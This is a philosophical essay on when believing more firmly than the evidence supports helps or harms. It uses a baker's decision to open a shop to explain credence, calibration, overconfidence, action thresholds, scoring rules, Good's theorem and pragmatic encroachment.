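# Certainty as a Practical Tool: The Uses and Risks of Believing More Than the Evidence Supports

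## What certainty, confidence and evidential support mean

A baker is deciding whether to open her own shop. She has looked at rents, footfall, the price of flour and what became of similar shops nearby, and together these give it about a 30% chance of success. She also has the impression that the people who get through years of starting work at four in the morning are mostly people who never doubted their shop would succeed, so she wonders whether being sure would help.

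People often believe things more firmly than their evidence supports, and sometimes they advise others to do the same, because confidence is supposed to help a person act, persist or persuade. Epistemology (the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge and justified belief) and decision theory address when this helps, as do psychology and economics, which can measure what confident people go on to do. *Psychological and Behavioral Consequences of Confidence in Knowledge* (Parker, Somerville and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the popular press and researchers on judgment hold very different beliefs about the effects of confidence. Researchers also disagree among themselves. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (Protte, 2025) lists studies that attribute rushed entry into crowded markets, failed businesses and wars to overconfidence, and then, in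 a footnote, studies that attribute to it greater effort, positions of influence and a readiness to take risks worth taking.

Certainty can be useful whether or not the evidence warrants it. A baker has overwhelming evidence that yeast raises dough, and being certain of it saves her the time of checking again. Certainty that her shop will succeed would go far beyond her evidence. It might still make her work harder or help her persuade a lender, but she would be overestimating her chances when she made plans.

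### Credence and the evidence behind it

Philosophers call the degree to which a person takes a claim to be likely her credence, written as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). An old way to measure credence is by betting. In *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, Jackson gives the example of a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow. Someone willing to pay 80 cents for it has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Likewise, the baker has a credence of 0.3 in her shop succeeding if 30 cents is her fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it does. The test is only a rough guide. Jackson repeats a well-known counterexample of a Zen monk who has opinions about which mountain he is looking at but won't bet on any of them because he is indifferent among all things.

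Real credences are much less precise than the notation implies. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, had 242 people identify objects in ten scrambled images and estimate their own scores. The participants then reported how sure they were of that estimate in several ways, including a seven-point scale, a bet of up to a dollar and a range they were 90% sure contained their score. If each person had a definite number in mind, these answers should have correlated fairly strongly. The average correlation was 0.11, compared with 0.46 for simulated people who had one coherent set of probabilities and answered with similar noise. So "her credence is 0.3" is a useful simplification, but a credence given to two decimal places is probably more precise than the belief it describes.

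Supported credence is the credence that a person's evidence warrants. Bertrand Russell had this in mind when he distinguished a man's actual conviction from a claim's credibility, which he defined as "the degree of credence that a rational man will give" (quoted in Jackson). The baker's supported credence is 0.3. Her actual credence might be 0.3, or 0.1 after a bad night, or 0.9 after dinner with an enthusiastic friend, but the rents and the records of other shops would still support 0.3. Her supported credence would change with new evidence, and would fall at once if she learned that the council was about to close the street for two years.

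Besides having credences, people have full beliefs. To fully believe a claim is to take it to be true and reason from it, rather than give it a probability. When the baker works out her costs, she takes it as true that the oven holds forty loaves and does not factor in a 1% chance that it holds thirty-nine. Philosophers disagree about how full belief relates to credence. Some equate it with a credence of 1, some with a credence above a threshold, and some treat it as a separate attitude (Jackson, *The relationship between belief and credence*, 2020).

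The natural idea that belief is credence above some threshold runs into trouble with lotteries. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.99 chance of losing. If 0.99 is enough for belief, a person ought to believe of every ticket that it will lose, while also believing that one will win. One reply is that someone who rationally believes each of many claims need not believe all of them together. Another is that high credence is not enough for belief. If so, becoming sure of something may involve more than raising one's credence, which matters for anyone who hopes to become sure on purpose.

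Calibration is the match between a person's stated confidence and how often they are right. Suppose the baker writes down 100 forecasts over a year, such as that the flour will arrive before six or that the rye will sell out. She gives half of them a credence of 0.7 and half a credence of 0.9. Of the 50 forecasts at 0.7, 35 come true, which is 70%, so she is well calibrated at that level. Of the 50 at 0.9, only 36 come true, which is 72%, so her confidence at that level is 18 percentage points too high.

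Measuring calibration requires many cases, so one bakery's success or failure cannot show whether 0.3 was the right figure for it. Calibration alone is also of limited value. Someone who knows only that 30% of new bakeries succeed, and gives every one a probability of 0.3, is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a promising bakery from a hopeless one.

### What "certain" can mean

When the baker asks whether she should be certain, she could mean a very high credence, a feeling of certainty, or a decision to stop questioning the plan. These usually occur together, which is why people use one word for all three, but each can occur without the others.

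A person can hold a belief firmly without feeling certain of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) describes a mother who cannot give up her belief that her son did not commit a murder, yet is tortured by doubt. The opposite case is more ordinary. The online essay *Doubt Certainty* describes feeling certain that the sun will rise over one's house tomorrow while admitting, when pressed, that the odds are below 100%, mainly because the house might not be there. *Some Worries About the Probability Account of the Feelings of (Un)Certainty* (2024) argues that feelings of certainty vary in ways that people's probability estimates do not. The baker may feel sick with doubt at midnight and calm after breakfast, but put the shop's chances at 30% both times.

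Ceasing to question a claim is also different from being confident in it. Friedman (2019), in *Inquiry and Belief*, argues that belief settles a question in a way that a degree of confidence does not. In Pautz's summary, it is irrational to inquire into something while believing it, but high confidence leaves inquiry open. On Friedman's view, a settled belief need not be hard to change. The baker can treat her recipe as settled and reconsider it when a batch fails. *Belief and Settledness* (2023) disputes the rule that one ought not to believe an answer while inquiring into the question. It argues that the rule is implausible if "belief" covers everything stored in a person's memory, and not really a norm if "belief" covers only what she is judging at this moment.

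A person can stop inquiring into a question at almost any credence. For example, a baker who has signed a ten-year lease may decide never to discuss again whether opening the bakery was a good idea, and still put its chance of success at 0.3.

Being certain or confident that a shop will succeed is a fact about the person, whereas "it is certain that the shop will succeed" is a remark about the evidence. Moon illustrates the difference in *Certainty* with Fred, who is certain that all vaccines are dangerous. "Fred is certain that all vaccines are dangerous" can be true even if Fred has no good evidence, but "it is certain that all vaccines are dangerous" could be true only if there were strong grounds for it.

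Philosophers disagree about how strong the grounds for certainty must be. Moon recounts Peter Unger's argument that hardly anybody is certain of anything. Unger reasons that a person with any doubt is not certain, just as a surface with any bump is not flat. A standard that strict would make the word "certain" almost useless. Bob Beddor replies, also in Moon, that the standard depends on the context. A microscopic bend in an antenna matters to someone building a satellite but not to someone repairing a television.

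Warranted certainty is confidence backed by evidence so strong that the remaining doubt does not change any choice the person faces. Descartes called a similar notion moral certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the French version of his *Principles*, which describes it as "certainty which is sufficient to regulate our behaviour", even about things that might, strictly speaking, be false. The same evidence can therefore be enough for one choice and too little for another. A baker who is 99.9% sure that a loaf contains no nuts can put it in the window, but she should check again before selling it to a customer with a severe allergy.

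Unwarranted certainty is confidence well above what the evidence supports, up to treating the claim as beyond doubt. A baker who is 35% confident in a claim when her evidence supports 30% is only slightly overconfident, but at 95% her certainty would be unwarranted. She may be unable to notice this by introspection because, as *Doubt Certainty* points out, certainty always feels as though it rests on evidence.

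### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists have used "overconfidence" for three different errors. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) gave them the names most researchers now use.

Overestimation is thinking that one's performance, ability or chance of success is better than it is. The baker overestimates if she expects to have 200 loaves ready by opening time and manages 140. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against other people, as she would if she thought her bread was the best in town when half the town's bakers make better bread. Overprecision is being too sure that one's judgment is accurate. She might be 90% sure that first-year sales will fall between $190,000 and $210,000, when nothing she knows justifies such a narrow range. She would be overprecise even if her best guess of $200,000 were sensible.

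The evidence is against all three having a single source, such as vanity, because overestimation and overplacement tend to show up in opposite places. On hard tasks people overestimate their scores but rank themselves too low against others, and on easy tasks they do the reverse. Moore and Healy explain this pattern by imperfect information rather than self-flattery. Someone who has just taken a quiz has imperfect information about her own score and worse information about everyone else's. Her guess about her own score therefore shifts towards what she expected beforehand, and her guess about the others' scores shifts further.

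Suppose everyone expects to get 5 out of 10 on a quiz. If the quiz turns out to be easy and everyone gets 9, a typical person might guess 8 for herself and 7 for the rest, so she underestimates her own score but still thinks she beat the others. If the quiz is hard and everyone gets 1, she might guess 2 for herself and 3 for the rest, so she overestimates her own score but thinks she did worse than the others. If the same pattern holds for running a shop, which is hard, the baker is more likely to overestimate her takings than to overrate herself relative to other bakers.

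Some overplacement may not be an error. Protte reports an objection by Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra that a majority can reasonably rate themselves above the median when their information is limited. For example, if two-thirds of bakers pass an inspection, including everyone in the better half of the trade, a baker who knows only that she passed has a 3 in 4 chance of being in the better half (one-half divided by two-thirds). Two-thirds of all bakers can then correctly say that they are probably better than the median baker, even though only half of all bakers are.

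Overprecision is more persistent. Moore and Healy cite studies in which people gave ranges they were 90% sure of, for quantities such as the length of the Nile, and the ranges contained the right answer less than half the time. Asking the question differently changes the size of the error but does not turn it into underprecision. Overprecision also appears in behaviour. If running out of bread costs the baker more than throwing some away, she should bake more than her best guess of demand, and the less sure she is of that guess, the bigger the margin should be. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* measured such adjustments and found them too small given what people actually knew.

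Researchers have not settled whether some people are generally overconfident. Li and colleagues found only mixed evidence of a stable trait. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, did find one that lasts over both short and long periods, which they call "core overconfidence", but they acknowledge that correlations between single measures tend to be modest. Either way, it is risky to assume that a person who shows one kind of overconfidence also has the others.

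### Why the outcome does not settle whether confidence was warranted

Suppose the baker's flour merchant has delivered on time every week for twenty years. She is certain the flour will come on Monday and plans accordingly. On Sunday night a bridge collapses, and the flour does not come. Her belief was false but still warranted, because warrant depends on the evidence she had when she formed it. Under any standard of evidence short of absolute proof, some warranted beliefs will be false.

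A belief can also turn out to be true when the evidence for it was weak. Suppose 100 bakers are each completely sure of success, but their evidence supports a confidence of only 0.3. About 30 of them will succeed, and they can truthfully say they were sure all along. Their evidence was no better than that of the roughly 70 who failed, who are less likely to be asked for advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from mathematics, in which a person comes to believe a necessary truth by guessing or wishful thinking. Her belief could not have been false, but she holds it for a very bad reason.

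Outcomes give some information about who read the evidence well. If one adviser had given the bakery a 0.95 chance of success and another 0.3, success would be about three times as likely under the first estimate, and failure fourteen times as likely under the second. A success should therefore raise the baker's trust in the confident adviser somewhat, but finding out which adviser is well calibrated would take results from many shops.

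### Four answers to the baker

On one view, her confidence should stay at 0.3, the level the evidence supports, and the stakes should affect only what she does. They do this by setting an action threshold, the credence above which opening the shop has the higher expected value. Defenders of pragmatic encroachment think the stakes also affect whether a belief is justified, so the more she stands to lose by being wrong, the more evidence she needs to be justified in believing that the shop will succeed. Others hold that a large enough practical benefit can justify her in believing it beyond what the evidence supports. Some would tell her to leave her credence unchanged and commit fully to the work anyway, since conviction, the feeling and resolve that usually come with certainty, may not require the belief.

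## The view that confidence should match the evidence and stakes should govern action

The best-known defence of keeping confidence in line with the evidence is moral. In *The Ethics of Belief*, the English mathematician W. K. Clifford describes a shipowner who is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. People have suggested to him that it may not be seaworthy, and an overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself of the storms it has survived, trusts in Providence and stops suspecting the builders. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance money.

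Clifford considers the shipowner guilty of the passengers' deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was safe, because he reached that belief by stifling his doubts when he should have investigated them. Clifford then supposes that the ship arrives safely and asks whether this reduces the owner's guilt. "Not one jot", he answers. The owner had the same evidence in both versions and exposed his passengers to the same risk.

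Clifford thinks the shipowner's belief does damage of its own, so it is not enough to blame him only for what he did. A man who is certain that his ship is sound can still have her inspected, and Clifford agrees that certainty is no excuse for skipping the inspection. But he argues that a man who already holds a strong belief, or wants to hold it, will not inspect the ship as fairly as a man in doubt. The belief will also affect choices he has not yet thought of, and a habit of believing what is convenient encourages other people to lie to him.

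Clifford concludes that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe on insufficient evidence, but this claim goes far beyond what his examples support. A widower's groundless belief that his wife liked his cooking probably harms nobody. Bivona, in *On W. K. Clifford and 'The Ethics of Belief,' 11 April 1876*, writes that Clifford's essay drew sharp criticism from Matthew Arnold, among others, and helped prompt William James's "Will to Believe" twenty years later. James's essay defends some beliefs that go beyond the evidence.

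A stronger version of the view drops the moral language and asks people to have the right credence, meaning the degree of confidence their evidence supports. This is also easier to live by, because a busy baker can still put her chances of success at 0.3, while Clifford says that a man too busy to study a question should have no time to believe anything about it either.

### The action threshold

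To find the baker's action threshold, suppose that opening the shop would leave her $100,000 better off than staying in her present job if it succeeds, and $50,000 worse off if it fails. Write *p* for her credence in success, *B* for the gain and *C* for the loss. Opening then has an expected value of

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*,

and staying in her job has an expected value of zero. Opening is better when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

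*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, which for the bakery is 50,000/150,000, or one-third. At a credence of 0.3, the expected value of opening is $30,000 minus $35,000, an expected loss of $5,000, so she should keep her job.

Now suppose she talks herself into a confidence of 0.5. She now expects opening to gain her $25,000 ($50,000 minus $25,000), so she signs the lease. But her evidence has not changed, so the expected value is still a loss of $5,000. If 100 bakers with the same evidence did the same, about 30 would gain $100,000 each and about 70 would lose $50,000 each, for a combined loss of about $500,000.

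Stakes can change the decision without changing the credence. If the landlord lets her leave the lease early, which cuts her possible loss to $40,000, the threshold for opening falls to two-sevenths, or about 0.286. Opening now has an expected value of $2,000, so she should open. The new lease terms are not evidence that customers will come, so her credence should stay at 0.3.

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may or may not have a disease. *The threshold model revisited* traces it to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked at what probability of disease treating and not treating have the same expected utility. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) calculates that if the benefit of treating someone who has the disease is nine times the harm of treating someone who does not, the doctor should treat whenever the probability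 of disease is above 10%, even if the patient probably does not have it.

The formula gives the right threshold only if the values put into it are right. If the baker would lose her house by losing $50,000, she should give that loss more than half the weight of a $100,000 gain. Clifford's shipowner had insurance, so his own loss from a sinking was small, and a threshold based on his own finances would have allowed him to send the ship out on very weak evidence. The threshold is much higher if *C* includes the passengers. Suppose an overhaul costs £1,000 and makes the ship safe, and the ship and everyone aboard are together valued at £100,000. Skipping the overhaul saves £1,000 if the ship is already sound and loses a net £99,000 if it is not, so the threshold is 0.99. Even an owner with good evidence for a credence of 0.95 ought to pay for the overhaul.

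### Thresholds for criminal verdicts

In 1968 the legal scholar John Kaplan applied this reasoning to juries. As Ligertwood explains in *The Uncertainty of Proof*, the jury should convict when the expected harm of convicting is lower than that of acquitting. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold probability of guilt is 10/(10 + 1), or about 0.91. If the two errors are equally bad, it is one-half.

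The ratio of ten to one comes from the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) explains why a threshold of 10/11 would not by itself produce ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction. The ratio of actual errors also depends on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries tell them apart from the innocent. Suppose 100 defendants come to trial and the evidence against each supports a credence in guilt of 0.95. The jury convicts them all, so about five innocent people go to prison and no guilty person escapes. The threshold has still kept the harm as low as it could be on that evidence. By Blackstone's ratio, five wrongful convictions are as bad as 50 wrongful acquittals, and acquitting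 everyone would have freed about 95 guilty people.

Ligertwood's main objection is that criminal courts do not let jurors work out a threshold of proof for each defendant. He imagines a man on trial for burglary during a spate of burglaries, who has a bad record, no job and no family to support. A juror who weighed the consequences might decide that freeing him if he is guilty would be worse than convicting him if he is innocent, and so convict on slight evidence. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe, whom *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* quotes, expected lawmakers rather than jurors to use a formula for the threshold, and to set standards for the whole trial system.

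Ligertwood found the formula more applicable to Australian civil cases, because judges there require stronger proof of fraud than of careless driving. Some lawyers explained this by saying that the gravity of an allegation and its consequences affect how probable it is. Ligertwood replies that the nature of an allegation can affect its probability, but the consequences of a finding can affect only the standard of proof. Fraud may be rarer than careless driving, which would make an allegation of fraud less probable, but the fact that a finding of fraud would ruin the defendant's reputation is not evidence that he is honest.

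### What inflated confidence costs

The same reasoning shows when overconfidence leads to the wrong action. Let *p* be the credence that the baker's evidence supports, *q* the higher credence she has, and *t* the action threshold. If *t* is below *p*, she rightly acts with either credence. If *t* is above *q*, she holds back with either. Her overconfidence changes what she does only if *t* lies between *p* and *q*, in which case she acts when she should not.

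Her expected loss in that case is (1 − *p*)*C* − *pB*. Because *t* equals *C*/(*B* + *C*), *C* is *t*(*B* + *C*) and *B* is (1 − *t*)(*B* + *C*). Substituting these gives

expected loss = (*t* − *p*)(*B* + *C*).

For the bakery this is (1/3 − 0.3) × $150,000, which is the $5,000 from before.

In a single decision, excess confidence costs money only if it changes what the person does. Raising her confidence from 0.30 to 0.33 costs the baker nothing, because she still stays in her job. Raising it to 0.34 costs her $5,000, the same as raising it to 0.99. But Clifford was right that people seldom use a belief only once. A baker who is sure of her shop also has to decide whether to buy the larger oven, borrow against her house or turn down a job offer in the second year. Each choice has its own threshold, and she cannot list all the choices in advance.

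A simple way to allow for this is to average over many decisions. Suppose that *B* + *C* is always 1 and that the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average cost is then the integral of (*t* − *p*) from *p* to *q*:

average cost = (*q* − *p*)²/2.

This is the area of a triangle whose base and height are both *q* − *p*. An excess of 0.1 causes an average loss of 0.005 per decision, and an excess of 0.4 causes an average loss of 0.08, which is sixteen times as much. The larger excess changes four times as many decisions, and the average loss from each mistake is four times as large.

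A small excess of confidence costs little. A baker whose confidence is 0.35 when the evidence supports 0.30 loses, on average, about $190 per decision with $150,000 at stake. Underconfidence of the same size costs as much, because a person who is too doubtful passes up things worth doing. At 0.1, the baker would lose as much on average as at 0.5.

The result also underlies the Brier score, a common way to grade forecasters. The score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (Sharma, 2026) derives it from the same costs, with every threshold weighted equally. Forecasting *q* when *p* is correct worsens the expected score by (*q* − *p*)², exactly twice the average cost above. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*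 (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces the mathematics to work by Shuford and others in 1966. A forecaster with a good Brier score therefore gives probabilities that are useful to many people with different stakes.

### Lopsided stakes

An even spread of thresholds is only an assumption. When one kind of error is much worse than the other, the threshold is close to 0 or 1, and a person who mostly faces such decisions needs an average that gives those thresholds more weight. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes a theorem by Schervish that nearly every scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities corresponds to some weighting of the thresholds. The logarithmic score, another common way to grade forecasts, weights each threshold *t* by 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1.

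With equal weights, raising confidence from 0.50 to 0.54 without evidence adds the same expected loss as raising it from 0.95 to 0.99. With the logarithmic weights, the second increase adds about thirteen times as much, and going from 0.95 to 1 adds an infinite expected loss. No real set of decisions has exactly these weights, since they add up to infinity. Still, when mistakes can be disastrous, the last few points of confidence are the most dangerous to add without evidence.

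The loaf that is 99.9% likely to contain no nuts is a case of this kind. Say the baker makes $5 by selling it, and a severe allergic reaction is as bad as losing $1 million. Selling it to an allergic customer without another check is then worthwhile only if the probability that it contains no nuts is above 99.9995%. If she rounds her credence up to 1 and sells the loaf, she overestimates that probability by only a tenth of a percentage point, but her expected loss is about $995.

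Lopsided stakes can also make overconfidence harmless. If a new pastry costs almost nothing to try and might sell for years, the baker should try it even if her credence that it will sell is only 0.1, so a credence of 0.9 instead of 0.3 would not change her decision. Critics of the Brier score have complained that it averages over thresholds no doctor would use. Flores and colleagues agree and propose averaging only over a plausible range, such as 5% to 20% for a decision about a biopsy. When the range is narrow, the same excess of confidence can do serious harm or none, depending on where the range lies.

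### What full certainty does to learning

Bayesian updating is the standard rule for revising credences. A person multiplies the odds she gives a claim by how much more likely the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a bakery that will eventually fail is four times as likely to have a month of poor sales as one that will succeed, whatever happened in other months. After each bad month, the baker divides the odds of success by four.

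| Credence at the start | After one bad month | After three bad months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The baker who starts at 0.99 eventually learns from the bad months, though slowly. Starting at 1 would prevent her from learning at all, because she would give failure a probability of zero, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. If something happened that she considered impossible, the rule would give no answer, because it would require dividing by zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against credences of 0 and 1 for anything except logical truths and falsehoods. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

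Certainty also removes the motive to look for evidence. Imagine a market test that always predicts correctly whether the shop will succeed. The baker at 0.3 would stay in her job without the test and gain nothing. If she took it, she would open the shop only if it predicted success, which gives her a 30% chance of gaining $100,000. The test is therefore worth $30,000 to her. A baker who is certain of success expects to gain $100,000 with or without the test, so she would pay nothing for it. Yet on the evidence both bakers have, the certain baker would benefit more from the test. Opening without it loses $5,000 in expectation, so taking the test and heeding the result would improve her prospects by $35,000.

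An imperfect test can become worthless to a person who is still well short of certain. Suppose a test gives the right answer 80% of the time. If the baker's credence is 0.3, she would open after a good result and stay in her job after a bad one, which makes the test worth $17,000. If her credence is 0.9, a bad result would lower it only to 0.69, still far above the threshold of one-third. She would open whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing to her. The same is true at any credence above two-thirds.

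### Good's theorem

The British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a person should never expect free information to make their decisions worse. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A bettor considering a horse called Eclipse can estimate its chances from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from everything the bettor knows about the race. Each estimate may be correct relative to its evidence, so Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the second.

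Good answered with a theorem that looking at free evidence before choosing has at least as high an expected utility as choosing straight away. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, adds that looking first has a strictly higher expected utility if the person gives some credence to a result that would make another choice better.

The proof is short. A person who does not look must choose one act for every possible result. A person who looks can choose the best act for each result, and could still choose the same act every time if she wanted to, so she cannot expect to do worse. In symbols, if *f*(*j*, *k*) is what act *j* contributes to expected utility when result *k* occurs, then

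Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*).

For the baker whose confidence is 0.3, opening after a good result on the 80% test adds $17,000 to her expected profit, and opening after a bad result subtracts $22,000. Not opening adds nothing. If she looks at the result first, she can open only when it is good, for an expected gain of $17,000. Otherwise she does best not to open, because opening regardless of the result has an expected loss of $5,000. Good was not the first to see this. Torsell describes a similar argument that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published in 1931, and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

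The theorem does not guarantee that evidence will help on a given occasion. Pettigrew gives the example of a person who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 to her, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. She plans to stay in, since going out averages 7. Then she learns, correctly, that it is not raining. Going out now averages 10, so she goes out. If it is windy, she gets 6 instead of the 8 she would have had indoors.

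The theorem also depends on several conditions. Pettigrew's statement of it requires the evidence to be true, exactly one of the possible results to occur, and the person to plan on Bayesian updating. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists another condition, that a person's acts must not affect which state of the world she is in. The theorem also covers only "free" evidence, which excludes evidence with any drawback in the person's eyes. If reading a gloomy survey of local shops would make the baker work less hard, it has a drawback and may lower her chance of success, so Good's theorem does not show that she should read it. This is probably the most serious gap in the case for always matching confidence to evidence.

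### Acting wholeheartedly on 30%

Critics of this view doubt that people can live by it. They say nobody gets up at four in the morning for years for something she expects to fail, and that a baker who keeps the odds in mind will work half-heartedly and give up early.

Defenders reply that a modest credence does not call for a modest effort. *Rational decision making in medicine* uses a threshold to turn evidence, which comes in degrees, into an all-or-nothing decision. A doctor who treats a patient at a 10% probability of disease prescribes the full dose, not a tenth of it. Likewise, if the bakery could gain $200,000, the threshold would be 20%, and a baker who put her chance of success at 30% should open it and run it as well as she can. If starting an hour earlier raises that chance by five percentage points, the hour is worth $12,500 to her before she accounts for the lost sleep. It is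 worth the same whether the chance rises from 30% to 35% or from 90% to 95%, so being surer of success would give her no better reason to start earlier.

Clifford also anticipated the worry. He thought that people often have a duty to "act upon probabilities" when the evidence is too weak to justify belief, because acting gets them better evidence. The baker, for example, could rent a market stall for a season to see whether customers come back.

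There is some evidence that people can act on probabilities in this way. Djulbegovic and colleagues gave 41 participants, nearly all of them practising physicians, descriptions of patients who might have a blood clot in the lung or a relapse of leukaemia. In the blood-clot cases the probability of disease was always 50%, while the benefits and harms of treatment varied. Fewer participants chose to treat as the harms grew relative to the benefits, as the formula implies they should. But the researchers had told them the rule beforehand, and a model that added intuition and anticipated regret matched their choices better than expected utility alone. The patients were also hypothetical, and writing a prescription doesn't require years of work, as running a bakery does.

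## The view that high stakes raise the evidence needed for belief itself

Defenders of pragmatic encroachment think the baker could know that her loaf contains no nuts while it sits in the window, and stop knowing it when a customer with a severe allergy asks for it, even though her evidence has not changed. If stakes affect only action, she knows as much as she did before the customer asked, but has more to lose by being wrong.

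The best-known examples are about a bank. Keith DeRose introduced them in 1992, and Jason Stanley used them in 2005 to argue for encroachment. A couple plan to deposit money on a Friday afternoon, but the queues are long. The husband remembers that the bank was open on a recent Saturday and suggests coming back the next morning. His wife points out that banks sometimes change their hours. If little depends on the deposit, DeRose and Stanley expect people to agree that he knows the bank will be open. If an important cheque will bounce unless the money is in by Monday, they expect people to deny that he knows. In both cases he has the same evidence and the bank does open.

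DeRose and Stanley explain this differently. DeRose's view, called contextualism, is that the standard for "know" depends on the speaker's situation, just as the standard for "tall" changes when the talk turns from jockeys to basketball players. Stanley thinks it depends on the situation of the person whose knowledge is in question, whoever is speaking. Only Stanley's view is a form of pragmatic encroachment, because it implies that a bigger cheque can take away the husband's knowledge, not just change what people mean by "know".

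### From knowing to acting

Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath also defend encroachment. They start from the idea that if you know something, you may act on it. Their argument applies to the husband with the important cheque as follows.

1. If he knows that the bank will be open on Saturday, he may rely on this in deciding what to do.
2. If he may rely on it, he may do whatever would be best if it were true.
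3. If the bank will be open on Saturday, the best thing to do is to drive home and come back in the morning.
4. He may not drive home, because the risk is too great.
5. So he does not know that the bank will be open.

The action threshold shows why premise 4 is plausible. If avoiding the queue is worth $20 to him and a bounced cheque would cost him $2,000, he should drive home only if he is more than 99% sure that the bank will be open. One visit on an earlier Saturday hardly supports that much confidence. When little depends on the deposit, he may drive home, so the argument does not apply and he can know that the bank will be open. His evidence is the same in both situations, so the stakes must determine whether he knows.

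A critic could say that he does not know in either situation, but then people know very little, because hardly anyone has perfect evidence about opening hours or anything else. Many critics reject premise 1 instead. Its defenders point to the way people criticise each other. Beddor's *Certainty in Action* repeats an example in which Hannah follows a hunch about where a restaurant is and leads her friend down the wrong street. The friend says Hannah shouldn't have gone that way because she didn't know the restaurant was there. As Beddor points out, this suggests only that a person needs knowledge to rely on a claim, whereas premise 1 requires that knowledge be enough.

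Baron Reed gives an example in which knowing something does not seem to be enough to make it reasonable to act on it. Hugo, who knows a lot of Roman history, gets a jellybean for each correct answer and a painful shock for each wrong one. He can also stay silent. When the experimenter asks whether Caesar was born in 100 BC, Hugo says nothing. He can sensibly explain later that he knew the answer but stayed silent because he wasn't absolutely sure and didn't want the shock. Fantl and McGrath reply that he could just as sensibly say that he was confident but did not know.

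That reply does not help with an example that Beddor adapts from Blake Roeber, in which hardly anything is at stake. A survey offers a keychain to people who can pick out true statements from pairs. One pair consists of "Boethius wrote *The Consolations of Philosophy*" and "Either 1 = 1 or Boethius wrote *The Consolations of Philosophy*". The second statement cannot be false, so a sensible person chooses it, even if she knows that Boethius wrote the book. If she could rely on everything she knows, she would have no reason to prefer it. This seems to me the best objection to premise 1, because the stakes are too low for a defender of encroachment to claim that they destroy her knowledge.

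### Why people treat claims as settled

A person with exact credences and unlimited time would not need full beliefs. She could list every way the world might be, weigh each by its probability and choose the best act. In *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, Ross and Schroeder (2011) use a small example to explain why nobody lives like this. Renzo has twenty minutes to return a DVD. An express train costs $3 and will get him there in time. A slower train costs $2, but there is an even chance that it won't stop near the shop and he will have to pay a $5 fine as well. The slower train costs $4.50 on average, so he takes the express.

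Renzo has treated many uncertain claims as true, such as that the fares have not changed and that nobody will rob him on the way. Suppose he now allows for a 1 in 10,000 chance that the scanner rejects his ticket and he has to buy another. The number of situations he must consider doubles from two to four, his cost estimates change by a fraction of a cent, and he still takes the express. With ten doubts of this kind, he would have 2,048 situations to consider and could not finish before the shop closed. The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, accepted that any workable decision problem must treat some uncertain consequences as certain.

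Treating a claim as settled also saves a person from making backup plans. Because the baker takes it as true that her oven holds forty loaves, she can order flour for forty, promise thirty to a café and hire one assistant. If she kept the question open, she would need a second plan for each in case the oven held fewer.

Ross and Schroeder conclude that believing a claim involves an automatic disposition to treat it as true in reasoning. The disposition has to be automatic because treating the claim as true is meant to save time, and deciding whether to do so would use up that time. It also has to give way when a mistake would obviously have serious consequences. Otherwise, the baker would sell the unchecked loaf to the customer with the allergy.

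Some defenders of encroachment give a simpler account, in which believing a claim means having a high enough credence in it for the choices one faces. Ross and Schroeder object that this makes belief too unstable. Stella is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam, but she would not bet her life on it to win a penny. On the simpler account, she would stop believing it as soon as someone offered her the bet. Ross and Schroeder hold that she still believes it but sets the belief aside for this one choice, so she doesn't have to form it again afterwards.

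They can still explain how stakes might affect knowledge by assuming that a person knows something only if she would be justified in actively believing it in her present situation. Actively believing something includes treating it as true. With the allergic customer at the counter, the baker would not be justified in treating it as true that the loaf has no nuts. On this assumption, she therefore does not know it, although she may still believe it in the background. Someone who thinks that Hugo knew Caesar's date of birth can accept the whole account of belief but reject this assumption about knowledge.

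### Relying only on what is certain

Beddor proposes the stricter rule that a person may rely on a claim only if it is epistemically certain, meaning that her evidence permits her to have no doubt about it. Someone who reasons that a shop is 99.99% likely to be open is relying on a claim about likelihood, not on the claim that the shop is open. People may still rely on many things, because Beddor's standard for certainty depends on context, as with the bent antenna.

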